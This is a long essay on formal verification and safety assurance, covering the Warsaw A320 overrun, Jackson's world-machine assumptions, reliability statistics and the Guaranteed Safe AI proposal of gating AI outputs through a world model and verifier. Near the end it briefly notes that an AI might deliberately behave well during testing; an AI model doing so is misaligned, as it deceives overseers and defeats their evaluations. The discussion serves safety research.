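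To rule out a contradiction among a model's statements, engineers can find one possible situation in which they are all true. Daniel Jackson's slides for the talk *hazards of verification* (2008) describe a method for Alloy, the modelling language he designed. Alloy's tool searches for a situation in which the model is true and the desired property is false. If it finds none, it picks out a set of statements that cannot all be true at once. If they all come from the model, the model contradicts itself and the apparent proof establishes nothing.

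One possible situation is not enough, because it might be a day on which nobody presses a button, and the machine must work on other days too. Gunter and colleagues therefore set a stronger condition in their reference model. Whatever inputs the world can supply, S must allow the machine at least one response, and every response that S allows must be possible in the world. S must also not constrain anything the machine does not control, since a programmer could otherwise satisfy R by specifying that passengers behave well. For this reason, *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) restricts a specification to shared phenomena and allows it to constrain only those that the machine controls.

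Zave has written that the framework shows exactly what it means to complete requirements engineering successfully, and "Four Dark Corners" lists the conditions. There must be proofs that R follows from W and S and that W and S are consistent. S must obey the restrictions above. Customers must agree that R expresses what they want, and somebody must check that each statement in W is true of the environment. Zave and Jackson describe these last two checks as informal. They are the only ones that involve anything outside the documents.

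### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. A pilot and a passenger died. The thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust to slow the aircraft, had come on late.

An aircraft needs reverse thrust on the runway but must not have it in the air, so software on the A320 decided when the reversers could work. Two years before the Warsaw accident, a reverser on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 deployed during the climb out of Bangkok, and all 223 people aboard died. Michael Jackson made the Warsaw accident the standard illustration of his scheme, and Daniel Jackson's slides credit the analysis to Michael's book *Problem Frames* (2001). The usual version of the analysis has four statements.

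- R: reverse thrust is available if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- W1: the wheel sensors send pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.
- W2: the wheels are turning if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- S: reverse thrust is available if and only if the wheel sensors send pulses.

By S, reverse thrust is available exactly when there are pulses. By W1, there are pulses exactly when the wheels are turning. By W2, the wheels are turning exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. Together, these give R.

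On a flooded runway, tyres can ride up on a film of water and stop turning, which pilots call aquaplaning.

| | Dry runway | Aquaplaning |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft is moving on the runway | yes | yes |
| Wheels are turning | yes | no |
| Sensors send pulses | yes | no |
| Reverse thrust is available | yes | no |
| W1 | true | true |
| W2 | true | **false** |
| S | true | true |
| R | true | **false** |

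The software met its specification, but W2 was false, so the proof gave no reason to expect R. Daniel Jackson showed this in one line on his slide, with a cross under the link between the aircraft and the wheel pulses and a tick under the link between the pulses and the reversers.

The real aircraft used a different sensor. According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the reversers would deploy only if each main landing gear was carrying at least 6,300 kg, enough to compress its shock absorber, regardless of wheel speed. The ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wings to destroy lift, would extend if both shock absorbers were compressed or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots.

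Other crews had reported sudden changes of wind near the ground, so the Lufthansa pilots approached about 20 knots faster than normal. They expected a crosswind and tilted the aircraft to the right to counter it. By then the wind had become a tailwind of about 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The right landing gear touched the ground 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. A pilot selected reverse thrust about four seconds later, with no effect. The left gear took the aircraft's weight nine seconds after the right gear touched, and 755 metres further on. The aircraft crossed the end of the runway at 72 knots and would have needed roughly another 310 metres to stop.

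The assumption that failed for the reversers was therefore that both main shock absorbers are compressed whenever the aircraft is moving on the runway. The two loads of 6,300 kg come to only about a fifth of the aircraft's weight, but a fast, tilted aircraft gets a good deal of lift from its wings and can run on one leg for some time. The spoilers would have removed the lift, but they needed either weight on both legs or fast-turning wheels on both sides, and for nine seconds they had neither. The designers had given the spoilers two signs of a landing that looked independent, but a light, fast touchdown on a wet runway probably prevented both.

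The Warsaw commission thought that aquaplaning probably affected the aircraft from early in its run, and that it badly weakened the brakes at the end, but attributed the nine-second delay to the left shock absorber. So Jackson's analysis is right in structure but relies on the wrong sensor. If "the wheels are turning" is replaced with "both shock absorbers are compressed", the deduction works the same way and fails for the same reason. But better wheel sensors would not have released the reversers at Warsaw, and an engineer who knew only the textbook version might have thought they would.

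The commission found the aircraft serviceable, and nothing in its findings suggests that the software departed from its specification. It blamed the crew's decisions first, because they could have abandoned the landing and flown round again, and the design second, because the crew could not override the logic. It recommended that Airbus study how to let pilots use spoilers and reversers in an emergency whatever the sensors indicated.

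In Jackson's terms, such an override would replace an assumption about shock absorbers with one about pilots. His 2000 lectures, *Problem Analysis and Structure*, distinguish parts of the world that obey physical causes from people, who are "biddable" because they can be instructed but not compelled. He thinks designers can almost always rely on an airline pilot. Users of a cash machine will not read a manual, so the designers' description of them has to allow everything they could physically do. At Warsaw the crew wrongly believed that both legs were down, and they had not reacted to the tailwind even though the cockpit instruments displayed it. An override would have been useful that day, but it would have taken luck for the crew to understand the landing accurately enough to justify using it.

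It can be difficult even to find out what S was. In its history of the flight, the commission says the wheel brakes depended on a wheel speed of 72 knots, but in its description of the braking system it rules out that condition and gives another, 0.8 of a reference speed that a computer calculates. Ladkin, in *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, rewrote the crew manual's account of the brakes in a formal notation and found that this helped to expose ambiguities and gaps in the account.

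### Parnas's four variables

David Parnas, who had worked on the flight software of the US Navy's A-7 aircraft, developed a similar scheme for control systems, with four groups of variables. Monitored variables are quantities in the world that the system should respond to, and controlled variables are those it should influence. Inputs are what the software reads, and outputs are what it writes. Five relations connect the four groups. The valve from the first section, with its limit set at 12 bar, illustrates each relation.

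| Relation | What it connects | For the valve |
|---|---|---|
| NAT | Monitored and controlled variables, as nature allows | Pressure in the tank is never below zero |
| REQ | Monitored and controlled variables, as people want | The valve is shut whenever the pressure is 12.5 bar or more |
| IN | Monitored variables and inputs | The reading is within 0.5 bar of the pressure |
| SOF | Inputs and outputs | "open" is 1 only if the reading is below 12 |
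| OUT | Outputs and controlled variables | The valve is open only if "open" is 1 |

The software is acceptable if NAT, IN, SOF and OUT together imply REQ. If the valve is open, then "open" is 1, so the reading is below 12, and so the pressure is below 12.5, as REQ requires. NAT, IN and OUT are domain assumptions in Jackson's sense, and SOF is what the programmers must achieve.

The scheme improves on a plain list because engineers must write something about every sensor and actuator. The valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island violated OUT, and the shock absorber at Warsaw violated IN. The scheme works better for a valve than for a road junction. Jackson points out that the requirement for a junction is safe and orderly traffic, which depends on drivers, pedestrians, the layout of the road and how long people take to cross it. These are linked only indirectly to the lamps and the sensors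 in the tarmac.

### Moving assumptions down a layer

Jackson's line between world and machine depends on who draws it. For someone writing an operating-system kernel, the programs that run on it belong to the environment. Hillel Wayne, a consultant who teaches formal specification, writes in *world vs machine* that another team's component is part of the world if that team isn't responding to you. So one engineer's domain assumption can be a requirement that another engineer may be able to prove. CompCert's proof, for example, replaces a programmer's assumption about the compiler with one about the processor.

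In the 1980s William Bevier, Warren Hunt, J Moore and William Young, of Computational Logic, repeated this step several times in one system. Hunt designed a simple processor and proved that its circuits, as he described them, carry out its instruction set. Moore verified an assembler that translated a language called Piton into that instruction set, and Young verified a compiler from a small programming language into Piton. Bevier also verified a small operating-system kernel, but for a different machine, so it was not part of the stack. They checked all the proofs with the same theorem prover.

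The conclusion of each proof in the stack was the premise of the proof above it. Anyone who proved something about a program in Young's language could therefore carry the result down to the circuits, provided that the program fitted into memory and caused no run-time errors. Moore's claim that a verified system behaves as specified if its gates behave as modelled rested on this work. Computational Logic still had to assume that the gates did behave as modelled, that the theorem prover was correct and that the programming language's definition was accurate. The first processor remained a design, but a chip maker later manufactured its successor, and Moore moved his assembler proof to it.

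However, nothing in the stack could read a sensor or switch a motor. The languages had no input or output, so the programs had almost no interaction with the world while they ran, and few domain assumptions were needed.

In 2021, Andres Erbsen, Adam Chlipala and colleagues at MIT added input and output by verifying a system that switches a light on and off over a network. Its program reads packets from an Ethernet chip, checks them and sets a pin that controls the bulb's power. They put the program, its device drivers, the compiler and a processor that runs the standard RISC-V instruction set into the proof assistant Coq. They then proved, in one theorem about all of these parts, that every sequence of reads and writes the processor can make to its devices is the beginning of a sequence the specification allows. An allowed sequence sets up the Ethernet chip, then repeatedly finds no packet,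 ignores an invalid one, or receives a valid command and sets the light to match.

Erbsen and colleagues were mainly concerned with mistakes between layers, where two teams may understand the same interface slightly differently. If both teams prove their part against one written interface, any disagreement prevents the proofs from fitting together. This catches mismatches even if the bottom layer is imperfect.

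They still assumed that unverified tools had correctly translated their processor into a configuration for a reprogrammable chip, and that the chip worked. They also assumed that the Ethernet chip reported the packets that had arrived and that the pin was connected to a working bulb. The theorem forbids wrong responses but doesn't guarantee a response. It permits a system that does nothing, like the valve routine that never opens the valve, because an empty sequence is the beginning of every sequence.

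Verified stacks remove assumptions about the machine. Jackson notes that most designers already take the machine's correct operation for granted. A fully verified stack under the A320's braking software would still have locked the reversers at Warsaw for nine seconds.

### What a list of assumptions can do

According to Daniel Jackson's slides, MacKenzie attributed only 3 per cent of deaths in software-related accidents to errors in code, and most of the problems arose in the interaction between people and computers. If that is roughly right, W and R deserve more attention than they get from people who prove programs correct. The strongest argument for writing W down is that other people can then find a false assumption, argue about it and even watch for it while the system runs.

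Robert Seater's safety argument for a proton therapy machine shows how the work of checking assumptions can be divided. The requirement is that the patient receives the prescribed dose, within a margin. Seater broke this into smaller statements, each about one component: the therapist selects the right patient, the network delivers messages unaltered, the database returns what it holds, and the beam equipment's largest error stays within the margin. A hospital manager can judge the first statement and a radiation physicist the last, and neither needs to follow the proof.

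People without such a list tend to discover their assumptions after something goes wrong. In 2001, by Daniel Jackson's count, 18 patients died at a hospital in Panama City after treatment-planning software computed the wrong doses from the data staff had entered. The manufacturer's representative said the system had "calculated the correct amount" for the input it received. Panama put three of the hospital's physicists on trial. The company had made an assumption about how staff would enter data, and the staff had made a different one about what the software would accept.

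This is a fair reply to Smith, since a lift company does not need a general theory of models to find out how far a car coasts. It also improves on Fetzer's distinction, because an engineer can use it to identify which particular things to measure. On this view, the disputes over Viper look avoidable, since a buyer who had seen W and S on paper would have known how much the ministry had proved.

But nothing in the scheme makes W true or complete. Checking the deduction won't reveal an omission, because adding a true premise to a valid deduction never makes it invalid. If an engineer adds "runways are sometimes wet" to the Warsaw assumptions, R still follows. Somebody has to notice that water can stop a wheel from turning, and then weaken W2. A missing exception therefore usually takes the form of a general statement that is too strong, which looks like any other assumption on the list.

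Other assumptions are left off the list because they are part of the notation. The Warsaw statements treat each fact as simply true or false, with no delays, so they cannot express a late signal. The rule that the machine and the world share a phenomenon already assumes that nothing between them distorts it. Jackson knew this and advised engineers to treat a noisy or slow connection as a separate part of the world with its own assumptions, but they can do so only if they suspect a problem with the connection.

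W can also stop being true. Jackson points out that it has to describe the world after the machine is installed, and the machine changes people's habits. Drivers take new routes when the traffic light system changes, and an attacker may study a list of assumptions to break one.

Jackson acknowledged that a lift's power may fail, its motor may burn out, its cable may snap or a sensor may stick. In his words, "There's no bound to the failure possibilities." He recommended dividing the problem between one component that provides a lift service on optimistic assumptions and another that looks for faults on pessimistic ones. But the second component needs its own W, and somebody has to think of the faults it should detect.

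His better answer draws on Walter Vincenti, a historian of engineering, who distinguished normal design from radical design. In normal design, engineers know from the start how that kind of device works and what usually goes wrong with it. Lift engineers, for example, inherit a list of assumptions corrected over more than a century of accidents, and have good reason to think it nearly complete. In radical design, the first people to build a new kind of device have to write the list themselves, and the proof will still go through if they leave out something important.

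## The view that the remaining doubt can be measured

Engineers who have written down every assumption they can think of still don't know how likely it is that one is false or that they have missed one. Reliability statisticians try to estimate that probability. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if people quantify the other risks of an aircraft or a power plant, it is unreasonable to exempt the software.

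The required failure rates can be extremely low. The best-known target for airliners is that a catastrophic failure condition should occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) explains this figure with a calculation. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has ten critical systems, and each system could cause a catastrophe in ten ways, there are a hundred ways to lose an aircraft. To keep the expected number of losses over the fleet's life to about one, each of these can have a rate of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour.

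### How far testing can go

Suppose a system fails at random at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). A tester who wants to claim with confidence C that the rate is at most λ needs a failure-free run so long that a system with the rate λ would have had only a 1 − C chance of managing it. Setting e^(−λt) equal to 1 − C gives

t = −ln(1 − C)/λ

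For 95 per cent confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the tester needs about three hours divided by the rate.

| Failure rate to be shown, per hour | Failure-free hours at 95 per cent confidence | Time for one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long testers should expect to wait for the first failure of a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing in a ten-hour flight. The wait was over a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side.

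Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a Bayesian argument, in which a person revises an initial belief in light of evidence. Someone with no prior opinion about the failure rate who has seen t₀ hours without a failure should put the probability that the system survives another t hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). The odds of surviving another 1,000 hours are therefore even after 1,000 hours without a failure, and even odds on a billion hours require a billion hours without a failure first. An observer who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants even odds on a million must have had roughly that much confidence before the test began.

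Testers have tried to get round this by fixing each bug they find and extrapolating the improvement. The returns diminish because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving the rare ones. After 40 failures in one military control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. Butler and Finelli extended the trend for a small experimental program down to the failure rate an aircraft needs, and found that the last bug that needed fixing would alone take more than 300,000 years to appear.

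Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let them vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, the program runs once a second and the failures are independent, the chance of a wrong majority in any hour is about 10⁻⁸. Without independence, it could be as high as one in a hundred. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that, because some inputs are hard for everybody, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Independence is also difficult to check in highly reliable software. Butler and Finelli point out that if two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a team could test them for a hundred years, probably see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that they were independent.

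### What a proof adds

Testing can show that failures are rare, but a proof covers every input, so it gives reason to think that the software has no faults at all and will therefore never fail, however long it runs. A person can be 99 per cent sure of this without observing the software for 340,000 years.

In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini did not think that proofs had earned this sort of confidence, for two reasons. First, a proof may contain a mistake, and people who learn that it does still don't know whether the software is excellent or dreadful. They expected better techniques to reduce this problem greatly. The second reason, which they thought more fundamental, was the gap between model and reality. Bridge builders allow for such a gap by making the bridge stronger than the calculations require, but nobody knows in general what it would mean to make a program stronger in that sense.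 Littlewood and Strigini believed that proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but had not yet done so for any.

### The probability of perfection

Littlewood later found a use for a proof that is probably, but not certainly, good enough. In the early 1990s he had helped assess the system that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a nuclear plant in England. Either of the system's two channels can shut the reactor down. The main channel is software with about 100,000 lines of code, too complicated for anyone to claim it had no faults, so the requirement was that it fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. The backup is hard-wired and so much simpler that someone might plausibly claim its design has no faults.

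Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it will never violate the critical safety properties, however long people use it. Here *a* is the probability that the main channel fails on a randomly chosen demand, and *b* is the probability that the backup is imperfect.

1. The system fails on a demand only if both channels fail on it.
2. The backup can fail only if it is imperfect. So the chance of system failure is at most the chance that the main channel fails and the backup is imperfect.
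3. Whether the backup is imperfect is a fact about the backup as a whole, and does not vary from one demand to the next. If a and b are known, learning that the backup is imperfect tells us nothing about whether the main channel will fail on this particular demand.
4. So the chance of system failure is at most a × b.

If a is one in a thousand and b is one in a hundred, the bound is one in 100,000. Multiplying them would be wrong if b were the backup's probability of failing on a demand, because the main channel's failure suggests that the demand is hard and that the backup may fail too. Step 2 is also cautious because it assumes that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main channel does.

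Perfection requires more than a valid proof. A backup with a flawless proof can still fail if its specification is wrong, and step 2 would then not hold. So b has to cover every way a verified channel might fail, including a false assumption about a sensor. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ credible for b.

In practice nobody knows a or b. An assessor has beliefs about them, which tend to rise and fall together. If the main channel fails in testing, the assessor may wonder whether the developers misunderstood when a reactor should shut down, and may then doubt the backup too, because the same people may have written its requirements.

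The effect can be large. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of such a misunderstanding. Without one, a is 10⁻⁴ and b is 10⁻². With one, a is 10⁻² and b is 1, because the backup is certainly imperfect. The averages are then about 2 × 10⁻⁴ for a and 2 × 10⁻² for b, and their product is 4 in a million. But the misunderstanding case alone contributes 0.01 × 0.01 × 1, or 100 in a million, so multiplying the averages would understate the risk by a factor of about 25.

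Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by separating out the probability C of a fault common to both channels, such as a misread requirement or a shared sensor. They assume the worst, that the system is certain to fail if there is one. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × a × b

where a and b are now the assessor's averages on the supposition that there is no common fault. In their worked case C is 10⁻⁵, a is 10⁻³ and b is 10⁻², which gives about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If the engineers improved both channels to 10⁻⁴, the product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would only fall to 10⁻⁵, because C would not have changed. The recommended limit in British nuclear assessments is also 10⁻⁵: assessors should not accept a smaller probability for common faults, whatever the evidence.

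Common faults of this sort do occur. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one the system had judged healthier could no longer send commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. A single mistake in how the system judged a computer's health had therefore disabled both the pumping and the warning.

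Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo found another way to handle the dependence, with the slogan "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95 per cent sure that a is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 per cent sure that b is below 10⁻⁴ can be at least 85 per cent sure that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. This is because the chance that at least one claim is wrong cannot exceed 5 per cent plus 10 per cent, however the claims are connected. The remaining doubt of 15 per cent is large, and it covers cases in which the assessor has no idea how bad the system might be. In later work, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues modelled two-channel systems whose backup is only "quasi-perfect".

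### Adding a record of safe operation

A belief that software is probably perfect becomes much more useful when combined with a failure-free record. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that a program is perfect, and has no idea how bad it is otherwise. If the program then runs for a year without failing, the assessor can use both the belief and the record to judge how likely it is to fail in the second year.

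Let y be the chance that the program, if it is imperfect, gets through a year. The chance that it is imperfect, survives the first year and fails in the second is 0.1 × y × (1 − y). The chance that it survives the first year is 0.9 + 0.1 × y. Dividing the first of these by the second gives the chance that a program that has survived one year fails in the next. This chance is small if y is close to 1, because even an imperfect program will probably survive again, and if y is close to 0, because an imperfect program would almost certainly have failed already. It is highest, at 2.6 per cent, when y is about one half. The observer with no opinion, who has seen the same year of operation, has to say 50 per cent. The assessor can also say that the chance of the program ever failing is at most 10 per cent.

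In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend and assume the worst about everything else. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, started from a single expert's claim about a probability of failure and the expert's doubt about that claim. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, worked out the worst-case probability of future failure-free operation over a collection of such inference problems.

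The method makes clear how much depends on the initial 90 per cent. That figure can come from the record of the process that produced the software. Littlewood and Strigini use an old rule for someone who starts with no opinion. After n successes in n attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight previous successes would justify 90 per cent, and 99 per cent would require 98.

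The year of operation must also resemble the years that follow. A decade of landings on dry runways gives little evidence of how an aircraft's braking software will behave on a flooded one.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

The doubt about common faults is a special case of a more general problem. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, were concerned with catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and accidents at particle colliders, for which experts sometimes calculate tiny probabilities. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the expert's argument is sound. The expert has calculated only the probability of X given A. The probability that people should care about is

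P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a proof, combined with figures for the hardware, gives a failure probability of 10⁻⁹. Suppose also that there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and that if it is, the system has a 1 per cent chance of failing. The case where the argument is sound contributes 10⁻⁹ × 0.999, or almost exactly 10⁻⁹, to the total probability of failure. The case where it is flawed contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or 10⁻⁵. The total is therefore about 10⁻⁵, ten thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. Improving the calculated figure to 10⁻¹² would hardly change the total, but halving the chance of a flaw would halve it. The same reasoning applies to the per-step error bounds that proponents of guaranteed safe AI want from a verifier, since those bounds hold relative to a world model.

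If a flawed argument meant certain failure, P(X|not A) would be 1 and the formula would become Littlewood and Rushby's, with C as the chance of a flaw. That assumption is cautious but often too pessimistic, because a system can be safe even when the argument for its safety is flawed. For example, when the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, its safety case relied on a 30-step argument that the yearly risk of destroying the Earth was below 2 × 10⁻⁹. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than the argument assumed, since nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. Their corrected analysis put the risk even lower, below 10⁻¹².

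Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three: the underlying theory may be inadequate, the model built from it may leave out something important, or the calculation may contain a mistake. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers' model neglected the reactions of one kind of lithium, though the calculation may well have been right for that model.

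A proof checker protects mainly against mistakes in the calculation. Suppose the chances of a bad calculation and an inadequate model are each one in a thousand. A perfect checker removes the first and leaves the second, so it only halves the total doubt. A second argument that does not share the first one's assumptions can reduce the doubt by more. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider gave three arguments. The first was that any black holes would quickly evaporate. The second was that if they did not, they would be unable to lose their electric charge. The third was that if both of these failed, the black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

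Ord and colleagues also looked for evidence of how likely a flaw is. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical model suggests that the rate would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The researchers treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, because a badly flawed paper may never be retracted. This supports one in a thousand as a starting estimate of the chance that an ordinary scientific argument is seriously flawed. It is less clear that this estimate applies to a machine-checked proof of a kernel, whose errors would be of a different kind.

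### The dispute over whether such numbers mean anything

The examples so far used one or two uncertain quantities, but a real safety case, the structured argument and evidence that a company gives a regulator, can contain thousands of claims. Researchers have proposed many ways to combine confidence in each claim into confidence in the whole case. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve of these methods for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016) and found counterexamples to nine. They could not properly test the other three because the published examples were missing or unsuitable.

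One of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples concerns formal verification. The safety argument lists 21 hazards, and verification results are the evidence that the engineers have eliminated 20 of them. With good evidence throughout, the method gives 80.1 per cent support for the claim that the system is safe. When Graydon and Holloway made the evidence for one hazard almost worthless, support fell only to 76.5 per cent, because the good evidence for the other hazards hid the problem. When they next described 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, support dropped to 7.9 per cent.

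Under another method, an assessor who was 99.9 per cent sure that the list of hazards was complete was 90 per cent confident that the system was safe, and an assessor who was 0.1 per cent sure the list was complete was still 86 per cent confident. This is alarming for anyone who worries about missing assumptions, because the method gives almost no weight to the chance that the list is incomplete.

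Graydon and Holloway also found very little evidence that any of the methods works. One group had tried its method on 31 master's students, and another had surveyed 21 experts, 13 of whom agreed that its method would lead to more accurate assessments. For most of the inputs, such as how strongly a given test supports a given claim, there were no trustworthy data. Graydon and Holloway proposed that researchers check whether different assessors get similar results from the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for one system get similar results, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. They noted that agreement between assessors is not enough, because a method that always reported "medium confidence" would pass that check.

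Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have tried to meet these objections in Assurance 2.0, their method for building safety cases. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) requires assessors to judge whether the argument is logically sound, and then to search for reasons to doubt it, before they calculate anything. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not apply to their method. A good part of their defence is this order of work, since a hazard with worthless evidence should stop the process before anyone averages it with twenty others.

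They also abandoned their own earlier formulas, which gave very low confidence for any large argument and depended little on its structure. The right formula depends on how the claims work together. Suppose an assessor's confidence in three claims is 90, 85 and 80 per cent. If all three must be true, confidence in the conclusion is 61 per cent when the claims are independent, and could be as low as 55 per cent when nothing is known about how they are related. If each claim independently rules out the same faults, so that any one of them is enough, confidence is 99.7 per cent.

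The choice matters in their example from AI. Researchers had estimated confidence in three claims from a safety case for an AI system: 48 per cent that its operators would detect a new kind of cyber attack, 81 per cent that they would then revise the safety case within five days, and 56 per cent that they would take the system offline within a day if the case no longer held. The old cautious formula gives zero for the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that each later claim assumes the previous one holds, so the numbers should be multiplied, giving 22 per cent. Mistaking the claims for three independent safeguards would give 96 per cent.

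The argument is too weak whether the 48 per cent should be 40 or 60, and the figures show that detection is its weakest step. Rough numbers are useful for this, but deciding whether a risk is 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁷ would require more accurate inputs than anyone has shown assessors can provide. Graydon and Holloway add that most of the methods include no guidance on what should follow from a number. If a regulator receives a confidence of 80 per cent, it is unclear whether the system should go into service.

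Bloomfield and Rushby accept part of this. They say that the probabilities in one of their own examples were "plucked from the air" and that the relations between the values matter more than the values themselves. They also argue that words can mislead as badly as numbers. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, officials interpreted "fair chance" differently. Managers relied on numerical estimates of risk before the Challenger space shuttle broke up in 1986, even though engineers were seriously worried about its seals in cold weather.

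Writers of standards also disagree. One standard quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measures such as program structure or defect rate, because the available methods did not produce results "in which confidence can be placed". IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical software.

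### Evidence about a wrong proof and a wrong assumption

There are fairly clear ways to estimate the chance that a proof is wrong. One proof checker processes a great many proofs, each a similar trial of the checker, so its users can count the bugs that would have let a false theorem through. They can also run a second checker, written by other people, on the same proof.

The doubt about some assumptions can also be measured. If a proof assumes that a lift coasts eight inches after its motor stops, a company can measure how far thousands of lifts coast. Industries have long kept figures on how often standard components fail.

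Doubt about a specification is harder to measure, because the people who test the software usually work from that specification. Bloomfield and Rushby give a model in which the specification is 99 per cent likely to be right. If it is wrong, the testers' way of judging results has only a 2 per cent chance of being right, because they derived it from the specification. A faulty system then passes its tests a third of the time. Requiring a specification that is easy to test reduces this to 13 per cent. The inputs are invented, but the point that tests can repeat a specification's mistakes is sound. Evidence about a specification has to come from people who judge the results by what they wanted the software to do, as users and accident investigators do.

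A monitor can meet its specification and still report a fault that isn't there. On 12 May 1997 an Airbus A300 flying as American Airlines Flight 903 stalled several times. A monitor that checked the flight-data equipment for faults treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of bad data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby observe that the monitor did what its designers required, so a proof that it met those requirements would have been correct. They argue that a roll faster than 40 degrees a second indicates bad data on some occasions and not on others, so its reliability as a sign should be measured as a frequency. In principle, an airline could have searched its flight records for rolls that fast and counted how many were real, though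 the records would have had to include stalls.

No count of this kind is possible for an assumption that nobody has thought of. The best substitute is the record of similar projects, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that the record may be too short and that the new project may differ too much from the old ones. By their rule, estimating the chance of failure at one in a thousand takes 998 successes and no failures, and there are probably nowhere near that many comparable verified systems with long service. Bhargavan's count of two specification errors in nine years of a cryptographic library is the right sort of evidence, but cryptographers write specifications from published standards, which most other projects lack.

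For a new kind of system, the probability that the assumptions miss something is an expert's opinion. Graydon and Holloway's tests can also be applied to such opinions. The first is whether experts who work separately give similar figures, and the second is whether the systems they trusted most fail least. The second test needs years of failure data, which a new kind of system doesn't have.

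## The view that a cautious model of the world is enough

Advanced AI systems have no long service record, so the statisticians' best source of evidence is missing. In 2024 seventeen researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, argued in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that such systems could still come with quantitative safety guarantees. They accept that every guarantee concerns a model and that no model matches the world perfectly. But they argue that a guarantee doesn't need a perfect match, because a model can be vague about almost everything as long as it allows for whatever the world actually does.

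They want this because they think testing alone is not enough. The paper's first author, David Dalrymple, directs a British research programme on the idea. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, points out that a test can reveal a problem, but a clean result gives very little confidence about prompts nobody tried. Users also build an AI into their own programs, which greatly multiplies the conditions that testers would have to cover. Co-author Nora Ammann gave two more reasons in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. An AI might deliberately behave well during testing, and a powerful one could change the world so much that the old tests no longer apply.

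### A gate between the AI and the world

The scheme has three parts besides the AI. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs would affect the world. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier uses the world model to check whether the effects of each output, or of a whole policy (a rule for choosing outputs), meet the specification. Outputs that fail the check are not used.

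Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, sketched how this might work for a self-driving car, and Ben Goldhaber, a third author, agreed.

1. A neural network takes in the camera images and proposes to accelerate and steer left.
2. The world model, which might use Newton's mechanics, gives the possible positions of the car and everything near it over the next few moments.
3. The verifier checks those positions against the specification, which might forbid collisions and very hard braking.
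4. If the chance of a violation is below an agreed threshold, the car carries out the proposal. Otherwise it slows down or pulls over.

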